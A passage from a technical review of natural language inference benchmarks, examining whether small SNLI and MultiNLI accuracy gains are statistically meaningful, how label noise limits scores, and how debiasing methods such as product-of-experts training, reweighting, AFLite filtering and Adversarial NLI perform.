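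The table applies the same 10% assumption to the published scores. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Comparison | Scores | Gap in test pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM and MwAN | 88.0, 88.3 | 30 | 0.34 |
| MwAN and CAFE | 88.3, 88.5 | 20 | 0.52 |
| CAFE and SAN | 88.5, 88.6 | 10 | 0.75 |
| ESIM and SAN | 88.0, 88.6 | 59 | 0.06 |
| ESIM and DRCN (single model) | 88.0, 88.9 | 88 | 0.005 |
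| DAM and ESIM | 86.3, 88.0 | 167 | below 0.001 |

None of the three steps is close to statistically significant, and even the full gain from 88.0% to 88.6% is just short of significance. ESIM's 1.7-point lead over DAM is far too large to be sampling error.

The 10% is an assumption, because the published accuracies don't show how often two models' errors coincide. The gap needed for significance falls to 0.44 points if the models differ on 5% of pairs and rises to 0.88 if they differ on 20%. A gain of 0.3 points would be significant only if they differed on no more than 2.3%. That is very unlikely for two different architectures, since Zhou and colleagues' figures imply that even two runs of the same BERT model differ on about 3% of SNLI's development pairs.

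### Statistical power

A gap that fails the test may still be real. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. If MwAN were truly 0.3 points better than ESIM, the measured gap would vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.32 points and reach the 0.63 needed to pass the test in only about 16% of test sets.

Researchers usually want a power of at least 80%. The smallest true gap that achieves this is the *minimum detectable effect*. With $d$ as the share of examples on which the models differ in correctness, it is approximately

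$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance in standard errors, and adding 0.84 puts the measured gap above that threshold on 80% of test sets. For SNLI with $d = 10\%$, the required gain is 0.89 points. Detecting a true gain of 0.3 points would take about 87,000 test pairs, nine times as many as SNLI has.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated this quantity for the GLUE datasets, which include MultiNLI. They found from the test predictions of ten strong models that the agreement between two models depends closely on their accuracies. They also collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers. In 57 of the comparisons, the paper claimed an improvement on the best earlier result.

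| Dataset | Test examples | Best accuracy, May 2020 | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain | Predicted next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched | 9,796 | 91.6 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 9,847 | 91.3 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 0.34 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |

The average claimed gains are larger than the detectable effects, but they include large early gains such as BERT's. The last column shows the gains Card and colleagues predicted from how gains had shrunk as accuracy rose. Each is smaller than its test set can reliably detect, and the one for MultiNLI's matched set is less than a fifth of the detectable effect.

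Only 46% of the 57 claimed improvements had adequate predicted power, and about 51% would probably have been significant. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues estimated both figures from the other comparisons. The results depend heavily on how much the models agree. The detectable effect on the matched set ranges from 0.08 points under the most favourable assumptions to 1.12 points under the least favourable.

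Applied to SNLI at 88% accuracy, their formula for agreement gives a disagreement of 7.7% and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.8 points, which is still larger than the difference in accuracy between ESIM and SAN.

Gains are harder to detect at higher accuracies because the remaining gains are smaller. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes a hundred times as much test data as detecting one from 80% to 81%. That estimate seems too high, because more accurate models also disagree with each other less often. Card and colleagues' formula for agreement gives about thirteen times as much.

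### Why significant results from weak tests exaggerate

A test with low power also overestimates the gains it detects. Suppose again that a new model is truly 0.3 points better and that the models differ on 10% of pairs. The result is significant only if the measured gap is at least 0.63 points, more than twice the real gain. The average significant gap would be about 0.8 points, 2.6 times the real gain, and roughly one in eighty significant results would favor the worse model.

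Card and colleagues give a similar example with a test set of 500 items, a true gain of 2 points and 90% agreement. The power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items the power is nearly 80%, and the factor falls to 1.1.

Publishing mainly record scores similarly selects for luck. If two equally accurate models differ on 10% of the test pairs, the one that happens to score higher will lead by 0.25 points on average, about the size of the steps between 88.0% and 88.6%.

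### From two trained models to two architectures

McNemar's test compares two particular sets of trained weights. A paper that introduces an architecture makes the broader claim that training it tends to give better results than training another. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared an architecture with itself to show how little a comparison of trained weights can support that claim.

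They used a bidirectional LSTM on seven tasks that involve labelling words in a sentence, such as finding the names of people and places. For each task, they trained 100,000 copies with different random seeds and randomly divided them into two groups, as if the groups were competing methods. They then paired copies from the two groups and tested whether their scores differed significantly. Since the methods were identical, a suitable procedure should find a significant difference in no more than 5% of pairs.

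| How they chose each pair | Pairs with a significant difference, range over the seven tasks |
|---|---|
| One run from each group | 10.7% to 34.5% |
| Best of 50 runs from each group, by development score | 9.4% to 29.1% |

The significance test correctly found that one trained network was better than the other, but the better network only had a luckier seed. Picking the best of 50 runs helped little because a run's development score poorly predicted its test score, with rank correlations between about 0 and 0.42.

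On SNLI the seed is probably a smaller problem. The rate of significant differences between runs exceeds 5% when changing the seed makes a network better or worse on many examples together. Zhou and colleagues found this effect to be strong on challenge sets such as HANS but not on SNLI, so two runs of BERT should differ significantly on SNLI less than 5% of the time. Differences in code and settings matter more than the seed. Gururangan and colleagues' ESIM scored 2.2 points below the published ESIM, a gap that would be highly significant under McNemar's test even though the architecture is the same.

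Reimers and Gurevych recommend training each method many times and comparing the distributions of scores. In *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), Steven Bethard objects to the usual practice of changing only the seed between runs. Bethard argues that an architecture covers all the models it could produce under any reasonable settings, and that different seeds at one setting give only a small and biased part of them. Bethard recommends also varying the learning rate, layer sizes and other settings when comparing architectures, and tuning the seed like any other setting when the goal is the best possible model.

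Bethard examined 85 language-processing papers and found that 24 used one fixed seed and another 24 compared models by varying only the seed. Yang and colleagues' average over ten runs is more informative than the competing single scores, but it reflects only changes of seed. Cases and colleagues found that other settings can change an SNLI score much more.

### How much tuning went into a score

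When every setting varies, it matters how many combinations each group tried. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the *expected validation performance*, the development score a group should expect from the best of $n$ randomly chosen configurations. Calculating it takes no extra training because it uses the scores from the search the group has already done.

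Suppose the group tried $N$ configurations and sorted their scores from lowest, $v_1$, to highest, $v_N$. The best of $n$ tries is no higher than $v_j$ only if all $n$ tries are no higher than $v_j$. Since a share $j/N$ of the observed scores are no higher than $v_j$, the chance of this is about $(j/N)^n$. The estimated average of the best score is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\left[\left(\frac{j}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{j-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

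For example, if four configurations scored 84, 86, 87 and 88, the expected best score is 86.25 with one try and 87.06 with two. A plot of this value against the number of tries, $n$, shows how much of a model's score comes from searching over configurations.

Which model is better can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression and a convolutional network to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression was better until about ten configurations had been tried, after which the network was better. In another experiment, the best way to use pretrained word vectors changed between a budget of one day and one of ten days. None of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference reported everything that Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting.

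Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula gives results that are too low on average for any budget above one try. It allows the same configuration to count more than once. With four configurations and two tries, 4 of the 16 possible draws pick the same configuration twice, as though the group had wasted a try. The unbiased version averages over sets of different configurations:

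$$\sum_{j=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, v_j$$

In the example, this averages the best scores of the six possible pairs and gives 87.33 instead of 87.06.

A bias of this kind can reverse a ranking. In simulations based on real document classification scores, Tang and colleagues found that an LSTM was truly better than a simpler network at budgets of 20 to 25 tries, but the original formula ranked the simpler network higher when the group had tried 25 configurations. They also found that the usual way to add error bars, resampling the observed scores, was unreliable. At a budget of 20, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Resampling can never produce a score higher than the best one observed, so it misses part of the uncertainty.

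When $n$ equals $N$, the corrected formula gives the best observed score, which is as noisy as any single maximum. The formula is therefore most useful for budgets well below the number of configurations tried.

Neither curve is common in SNLI papers. Yang and colleagues give the ranges they searched, such as one to three blocks of layers and learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.003, but these ranges do not show how many combinations they tried. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether a 0.3-point gain came from a better design or a longer search.

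### Reusing the test set

Nobody appears to have collected new SNLI pairs to check how far the best published scores reflect luck on the reused test set.

The nearest evidence in language processing comes from the reading comprehension dataset SQuAD, which researchers had competed on for almost four years. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares the submitted models on old and new test data and reports no sign that they had overfitted the old test set. It cites similar results for three image datasets and for many Kaggle competitions. SNLI is less well protected against overfitting than SQuAD or the Kaggle competitions because its test labels are public. SQuAD's organizers ran every submission on a hidden test set.

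Part of the explanation is that competing models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets for the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones. When models make the same mistakes, testing twenty of them gives fewer chances for a lucky score than testing twenty unrelated ones.

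If twenty models are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best of their SNLI test scores is expected to exceed their true accuracy by 0.6 points. The excess is smaller if the models make similar errors. It falls to 0.42 points if any two models differ in correctness on 10% of the test pairs, and to 0.30 if they differ on 5%. Even 0.30 points is as large as the gain from ESIM to MwAN. The studies of other datasets make a large effect unlikely, but an effect of 0.3 points would be hard to detect with a new test set the size of SNLI's.

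### Where the labels run out

Even a perfect reader would not score 100% on these datasets, because some gold labels are wrong or arbitrary. *IndoNLI* (2021), a paper on an Indonesian dataset, reports that individual votes match the gold label about as often in MultiNLI (88.7%) as in SNLI. The majority label differed from the sentence writer's label for 6.8% of the validated pairs in SNLI and 5.6% in MultiNLI. If the pairs that have only the writer's label are similar, a majority would choose a different label for about one SNLI training pair in fifteen.

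Five votes are also too few to settle a close case. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) describes ChaosNLI, a dataset for which workers gave 100 new labels to each development pair whose gold label had won only three of five votes. These were 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI's matched set. Workers had to pass a test on pairs with an obvious answer, and 40% failed. The researchers kept mixing such pairs into the work to catch careless labeling.

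| | SNLI | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs relabelled | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| Majority label changed | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Changed labels as a share of the whole development set | 3.8% | 5.1% |

In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original votes were for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new votes were for neutral. In another pair, the premise describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new votes were 50 for entailment and 50 for neutral, so a larger panel would not produce a reliable label.

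If the new majority labels are right, a model that labeled every pair correctly would score about 96% against the original labels on SNLI's development set and 95% on MultiNLI's. The true maximum scores could be lower, because Nie, Zhou and Bansal did not relabel the other 85% of the pairs. Banerjee and colleagues' T5 model is within about two points of both figures.

The effect is clearer on the relabelled pairs. Nie, Zhou and Bansal had a second panel provide another 100 labels for each of 200 pairs per dataset. They also tested nine models, of which RoBERTa-large was the most accurate. The table shows how often the second panel's majority label and RoBERTa-large's prediction matched the original gold labels and the new ones.

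| | SNLI, original labels | SNLI, new labels | MultiNLI, original labels | MultiNLI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second panel of 100 people | 77.5 | 94 | 66 | 86 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 63.5 |

Judged by the original labels, RoBERTa-large was about as accurate as a panel of a hundred people. The panel's scores could be off by about six points, but they leave a model little room to improve except by predicting how the five original annotators happened to vote. Judged by the new labels, the model was 15 points behind the panel on SNLI and 22 points behind on MultiNLI, so it had real weaknesses that didn't show up under the original labels.

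The accuracy of all the models fell from about 90% on the relabelled pairs that people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least. Most of the errors the models shared were on pairs that people disagreed about.

### Mistakes and real disagreement

Annotators may disagree because some were careless or because the sentences have more than one reasonable reading. Bowman and Dahl also point to a third cause, instructions too vague to determine an answer. Their example of reasonable disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich", which depends on what counts as a sandwich. On such pairs, a model can outscore a typical annotator by learning which answer most people give.

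Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, with more than one label allowed, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the anonymized explanations, including their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if no annotator who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

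| | Labels per pair | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After annotators checked their own labels | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| After the other annotators checked them | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By this definition, 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%) had at least one error. After annotators withdrew their mistakes, an average of 1.50 labels per pair remained, so many pairs have more than one defensible label. The 37.6% counts mistakes by the four new annotators, and only on pairs that the original annotators had disagreed on, so it is not an error rate for MultiNLI.

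One pair shows both kinds of variation. The premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, apparently after misreading the amount, and later rejected that answer. Another chose contradiction and also withdrew it, although two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. The remaining two chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and they kept that answer.

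Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement with several sources of error. In their basic model, annotator $i$'s label for pair $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the pair, $\rho_i$ the annotator's lasting habits and $\sigma_{ijt}$ passing influences such as tiredness. They found evidence for all three kinds of error in the VariErr data. More votes average out the effects of habit and tiredness, but not an ambiguity that affects every reader. Collecting 100 votes instead of five therefore corrects some labels and only measures the disagreement over others more precisely.

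Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to mark logical words such as "not", "every" and "most" in ChaosNLI's sentences. These features explained only a few percent of the variation between pairs in how much people disagreed. The result may not hold for the easier pairs that ChaosNLI leaves out.

The gains above 88% on SNLI are small compared with the number of doubtful labels. SAN's lead over ESIM is 59 test pairs, while the 100-person panel overturned 378 labels in a development set of almost the same size. A new model could gain 59 pairs by understanding more sentences, by matching more of the doubtful labels, or by luck, and readers can't tell which from its accuracy alone.

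Nie, Zhou and Bansal question whether improving on the remaining pairs is useful, and suggest comparing a model's probabilities for the three labels with the proportions of people who chose each label. On their scale of mismatch, where 0 means identical proportions, the second panel of people scored 0.06 on the SNLI pairs and the best of the nine models scored 0.22. DistilBERT, the least accurate of the nine, was the best on a related measure, so higher accuracy did not bring a model closer to the spread of human opinion.

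## Attempts to remove artifacts from training and data

Researchers have tried to reduce models' reliance on artifacts by changing the training procedure, deleting examples from existing datasets, and collecting new data with different methods. Each approach needs a rule for deciding which patterns are artifacts.

### When a correlation counts as an artifact

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed the strictest rule, that in a language understanding task no single word should carry information about the label. Under this rule, every correlation between one word and a label is an artifact. Their example is "amazing", which usually appears in positive film reviews but can appear in a negative one through negation or sarcasm, so a competent reader takes in the whole sentence. A company that only wants to sort reviews can sensibly use the correlation, but a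 researcher who wants to test language understanding has to remove it.

Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from an unbiased source and rejects some of them. Suppose that there are two labels and that the writer rejects examples pairing a certain word with the second label with probability $r$. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the first label is

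$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The share is 0.5 without bias, 0.67 when $r = 0.5$ and 1 when $r = 1$. It does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias and makes it easier to detect.

Their test for SNLI compares $\hat{p}$, the share of a word's $n$ occurrences that have a given label, with the one third expected by chance:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 1/3}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{2}{3} / n}}$$

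The test covers about 28,000 words, so it requires a $z$ of roughly 5. A word that occurs 100 times fails if at least 57% of its occurrences have one label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The PMI of that common word is only 0.07, so a ranking by PMI would miss it. The test identifies "for" and "to" as signs of neutral pairs, and "there" and "near" as signs of entailment.

Models seem to learn these slight correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to an SNLI-trained version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it statistically with the 50 most weakly linked. The label's predicted probability was higher for the strongly linked words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural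 and may not reflect how a model treats the words in full sentences.

The objection to the rule is that some correlations come from what words mean. By Potts's argument about general hypotheses, "animal" would be linked to entailment even if writers had no habits. Gardner and colleagues answer that such correlations reflect how often people use words, whereas understanding depends on how words combine. However, they make an exception in a separate analysis of whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. There they say that some strong correlations, such as those for "have" and "of", are not artifacts because the grammar almost fixes the answer, although the strict definition would include them.

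They also concede that treating single words as the simple features is somewhat arbitrary. If word pairs also counted, more correlations would be artifacts, and a whole premise and hypothesis, taken as one feature, would determine the label completely. The test is useful for measuring how far a dataset departs from balance, but it does not prove that a model should ignore a word that fails it.

### Product-of-experts training

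Most debiased training methods avoid this question by letting a deliberately limited model define the artifacts. Two groups developed *product-of-experts* training at about the same time: He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, and Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. With a hypothesis-only model, it works as follows:

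1. Train a biased model on the hypotheses alone, then freeze its weights.
2. Train the main model on both sentences. For each label, add the logarithm of the biased model's probability to the logarithm of the main model's, and turn the sums back into probabilities. Compute the training loss from these combined probabilities, but update only the main model.
3. At test time, drop the biased model and use the main model alone.

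Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, which gives the method its name. If the main model gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the biased model gives it $b_k$, the combined probability is

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k b_k}{\sum_j p_j b_j}$$

The loss is $-\log \hat{p}_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Its gradient raises the main model's score for $y$ in proportion to $1 - \hat{p}_y$, rather than $1 - p_y$ as in ordinary training.

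Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is outside" and the label is contradiction. The biased model gives contradiction 0.95, neutral 0.03 and entailment 0.02. The untrained main model gives each label one third, so the combined probabilities are the same as the biased model's. The push is then 0.05, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. The table adds two other cases with the same main model.

| Example | Biased model's probability for the correct label | Push, ordinary training | Push, product of experts |
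|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody is outside", correctly a contradiction | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| A hypothesis with no clue | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "Nobody is outside", correctly an entailment | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The main model therefore learns little from pairs the biased model gets right and most from those it gets wrong. If the biased model got every pair right, the main model would learn nothing. He et al. tested a milder case by putting the name of a label in front of each SNLI hypothesis. The name was correct with a fixed probability in training and otherwise random, while in the test data it was always random. When that probability was 90%, ordinarily trained models lost about 20 points, and the debiased ones lost at most about 5.

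Clark and colleagues use Bayes' rule to justify multiplying the two models' probabilities. If the clues and the rest of an example are independent once the label is known, and the labels are equally common, the product gives the right answer, and the main model is left to account for everything except the clues. Real data may not meet these conditions. In one artificial dataset, a second code word showed whether the first was a reliable clue. The main model learned to cancel out the biased model. When the first word was unreliable, the main model gave the label that word suggested an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

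Their remedy, the *learned mixin*, multiplies the biased model's log-probabilities by a factor that the main model computes for each example. This raised accuracy on that dataset from 71.9% to 75.8%. On other tasks the factor tended to shrink towards zero, which switches the debiasing off, so they added a penalty to prevent this. They used the test sets to choose the strength of the penalty, so the results with it are somewhat optimistic.

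### Gains on HANS and losses elsewhere

He and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with different biased models and tested it on HANS, where word overlap suggests the wrong label for half of the pairs. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, converted from their reported F1 scores. The last row gives the range over McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 ordinary BERT runs.

| Training | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MultiNLI |
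|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 0 | 6 | 84.5 |
| Product of experts, hypothesis-only biased model | 69 | 14 | 26 | 84.3 |
| Product of experts, biased model with overlap features | 62 | 27 | 47 | 81.7 |
| 100 ordinary runs | 5–55 | 1–14 | 3–24 | 83.6–84.8 |

The ordinary BERT in He and colleagues' experiments did about as badly as the worst of the 100 runs, which makes the gains look larger than they are. BERT debiased with the hypothesis-only biased model clearly beat the best ordinary run on overlap cases but only about matched it on the other two. BERT debiased with the overlap features beat the best run on all three but lost 2.8 points on MultiNLI. He and colleagues report no spread between seeds. They trained the debiased BERT for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for four, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

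Debiasing helped weaker models less and reduced their MultiNLI accuracy more. With the hypothesis-only biased model, DAM's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 72.2% to 68.6% and ESIM's from 78.1% to 75.0%. DAM still failed on almost all the non-entailed overlap cases, as expected, because it cannot represent word order.

Clark and colleagues used a biased model with overlap features and compared several ways of discounting it.

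| Training of BERT-base | HANS, all pairs | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Learned mixin | 64.0 | 84.3 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |

Reweighting, the simplest method, did best on HANS. It multiplies each example's loss by one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label. Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between ordinary BERT runs on HANS, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. The gains of 5.5 points for product of experts and 6.8 for reweighting are probably real, but the learned mixin's gain of 1.6 could easily be chance. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between runs and suspected that their more complex methods increased it.

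### A 2026 study on SNLI

Mathew trained ELECTRA-small, a transformer with 14 million parameters, on all of SNLI. Debiasing reduced its agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%, a drop of 476 test pairs, which is probably too large to be run-to-run noise. Accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, or about 20 test pairs, which is no more than the usual difference between two runs.

Despite the paper's title, the method is a form of reweighting. It divides each example's loss by the biased model's confidence in its preferred label, raised to the power 1.5. Because the weight does not depend on whether that label is correct, the method also gives less weight to pairs on which the biased model is confidently wrong, the pairs that product-of-experts training emphasizes most. The published weights do not match the formula. For confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, the formula gives weights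 in a ratio of 3.7 to 1, but the paper lists 2.74 and 0.27, a ratio of about 10 to 1.

Mathew reports no repeated runs and no scores on HANS or any other NLI dataset. On 150 SNLI test pairs with both negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%. The gain is about six pairs, too few to rule out chance.

### Reweighting judged by transfer

A challenge set such as HANS tests for one shortcut, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, judged their method on other datasets. They give each training example the weight

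$$w = \frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\,P(y \mid h) + \epsilon}$$

where $P(y \mid h)$ is the probability of the correct label given the hypothesis alone. They estimated it with BERT models that had not trained on the example in question. A contradiction that BERT predicts with probability 0.95 gets a weight of 1.05. An example with probability 0.02 would get a weight of 50 if $\epsilon$ were 0, so a small error in the estimate could change the weight enormously. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 reduces this weight to 8.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about how the bias arises, the weighting without $\epsilon$ is equivalent to training on data whose hypotheses reveal nothing about the label.

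The table gives DIIN's accuracy.

| Training set | $\epsilon$ | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | No weights | 87.0 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| SNLI | 0.01 | 78.9 | 54.5 | 52.7 | 46.2 |
| SNLI | 0.1 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 53.5 | 47.8 |
| MultiNLI | No weights | 68.5 | 76.2 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| MultiNLI | 0.02 | 61.4 | 66.7 | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| MultiNLI | 0.1 | 64.2 | 71.5 | 58.4 | 48.8 |

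Even with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the model lost 3.4 to 4.7 points on the dataset it was trained on, and about as much when trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI or the reverse. The two datasets have overlapping artifacts. The best gains on SICK were 1.4 and 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the DIIN runs, and RoBERTa's scores on SICK had a standard deviation of 0.77 points between seeds, so these gains could be due to chance.

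The 7.6-point gain from MultiNLI to JOCI is much more convincing, because accuracy on JOCI rose at every value of $\epsilon$ that Zhang and colleagues tried. It probably rose because MultiNLI's clues are misleading on JOCI. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random example with a label above a random example without it. Their hypothesis-only model trained on MultiNLI had an AUC of 0.459 on JOCI, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUC from SNLI to SICK was 0.625, so some of SNLI's clues carry over to SICK, even though fastText's accuracy there was no better than chance.

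### Filtering the data

AFLite, the filtering method that Phang and colleagues examined, removes predictable examples without anyone having to identify the artifact. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes it in full. The method fine-tunes RoBERTa-large on a tenth of the training data, sets that tenth aside, and uses the model to turn every other example into a fixed vector. It then repeatedly splits these examples at random, trains a linear classifier on one part and predicts the labels of the other. An example's *predictability score* is the share of its predicted labels that are correct. AFLite deletes the examples with the highest scores and repeats the splitting and scoring until too few examples exceed a threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

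Filtering reduced SNLI from 550,000 training pairs to 182,000. The table compares RoBERTa-large models trained on the full data, on the filtered data and on a random sample as large as the filtered set. It gives their mean accuracy on HANS's non-entailed pairs over five seeds, with standard deviations.

| Training data | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 21.7 ± 7.1 |
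| Random 182,000 pairs | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 13.8 ± 2.9 |
| Filtered 182,000 pairs | 94.1 ± 3.5 | 46.3 ± 6.0 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |

The 18-point gain over the full data on subsequence cases is about six times its standard error. The gain on constituent cases is almost as large, but it is only about twice its standard error and could be due to chance. Compared with the random sample, filtering helped on all three types of case.

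Le Bras and colleagues write that the filtered model matched or beat the full one on every benchmark, within a standard deviation. But on expert-written examples about who did what to whom, accuracy fell from 72.6% (standard deviation 1.3) to 69.9% (0.9). On examples that need world knowledge, filtering raised accuracy from 51.8% to 53.9%, but the model trained on the random sample reached 56.4%. Their main tables do not give the filtered model's accuracy on ordinary SNLI test data, so the loss of accuracy there is unclear.

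*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* also filtered SNLI more heavily, to 92,000 training pairs, to make a harder benchmark. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and the accuracy of a version that sees only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Human accuracy, measured from SNLI's original five votes, fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. Filtering evidently kept a larger share of mislabelled or ambiguous pairs, as well as pairs that RoBERTa misunderstands.

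Gardner and colleagues' test suggests that filtering affects common words as well as obvious ones such as "nobody". They found far fewer correlations between words and labels in the training pairs that Swayamdipta and colleagues had classed as ambiguous for RoBERTa than in a random sample of the same size. But they considered it unsatisfying to discard whole pairs because of one word, and warned that strict filtering could remove a word like "nobody" from the data altogether.

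### Writers who try to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to write hypotheses that a trained model would get wrong. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis and immediately saw the model's probabilities. If the model chose the right label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked the hypotheses that the model had misclassified. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process.

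The resulting dataset, ANLI, has 162,865 training pairs and 3,200 test pairs. The test sets contain only verified examples that fooled the model, but the training set also includes examples that the model got right. To check whether models relied on workers' personal writing habits, the researchers reserved some workers for the test sets. The models scored nearly as well on those workers' examples.

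The table compares RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and a fact-checking dataset with a hypothesis-only version of the same model.

| Test set | Model that writers tried to fool | Both sentences | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | BERT-large | 73.8 | 49.7 |
| ANLI round 2 | RoBERTa | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| ANLI round 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 44.4 | 42.8 |
| SNLI | – | 92.6 | 71.4 |

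The hypothesis-only model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29.4% and 33.1% on ANLI, no better than guessing, so the clues it had learned from those datasets did not help. With ANLI in its training data, it scored 9 to 16 points above chance (one third), so ANLI's writers had left clues too. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa scored less than three points higher with the premise than without it, a difference within the sampling error for about 1,000 test pairs. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difficulty of the examples.

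The model that writers tried to fool is at a disadvantage on the resulting test set. On round 3 of ANLI, XLNet, a pretrained transformer with a different design, scored 48.3%, compared with 44.4% for RoBERTa trained on the same data. ANLI scores therefore partly reflect how much a model's weaknesses resemble RoBERTa's.

Adding ANLI to the training data barely changed RoBERTa's accuracy on the older datasets, which went from 92.7% to 92.6% on SNLI and from 90.6% to 91.0% on matched MultiNLI. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on SNLI's Hard subset and fell by 0.5 on the word-overlap stress test. The numerical stress test improved most, from 62.1% to 80.6%, perhaps because ANLI's writers relied heavily on numbers and dates in the first two rounds. Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5.25 points between RoBERTa-large runs on that test, so the gain is about two and a half times the standard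 deviation of the difference between two runs.

### Fewer clues but no better transfer

Changing the writing task also reduced the clues. When Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues had annotators edit sentences instead of writing them from scratch, hypothesis-only accuracy fell by up to 17 points. They also tried a *contrast* task, in which annotators were given two similar premises and wrote one sentence that was true of only the first and another that was false of only the first.

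The researchers mainly wanted to know whether training on the new data helped models on other tasks. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on each dataset of 8,500 pairs, then on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of harder language tests. The table gives the average score and its standard deviation over three restarts.

| First training step | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 ± 1.2 | 62.7 ± 1.3 |
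| Write three sentences, as for MultiNLI | 72.2 ± 0.1 | 67.7 ± 0.0 |
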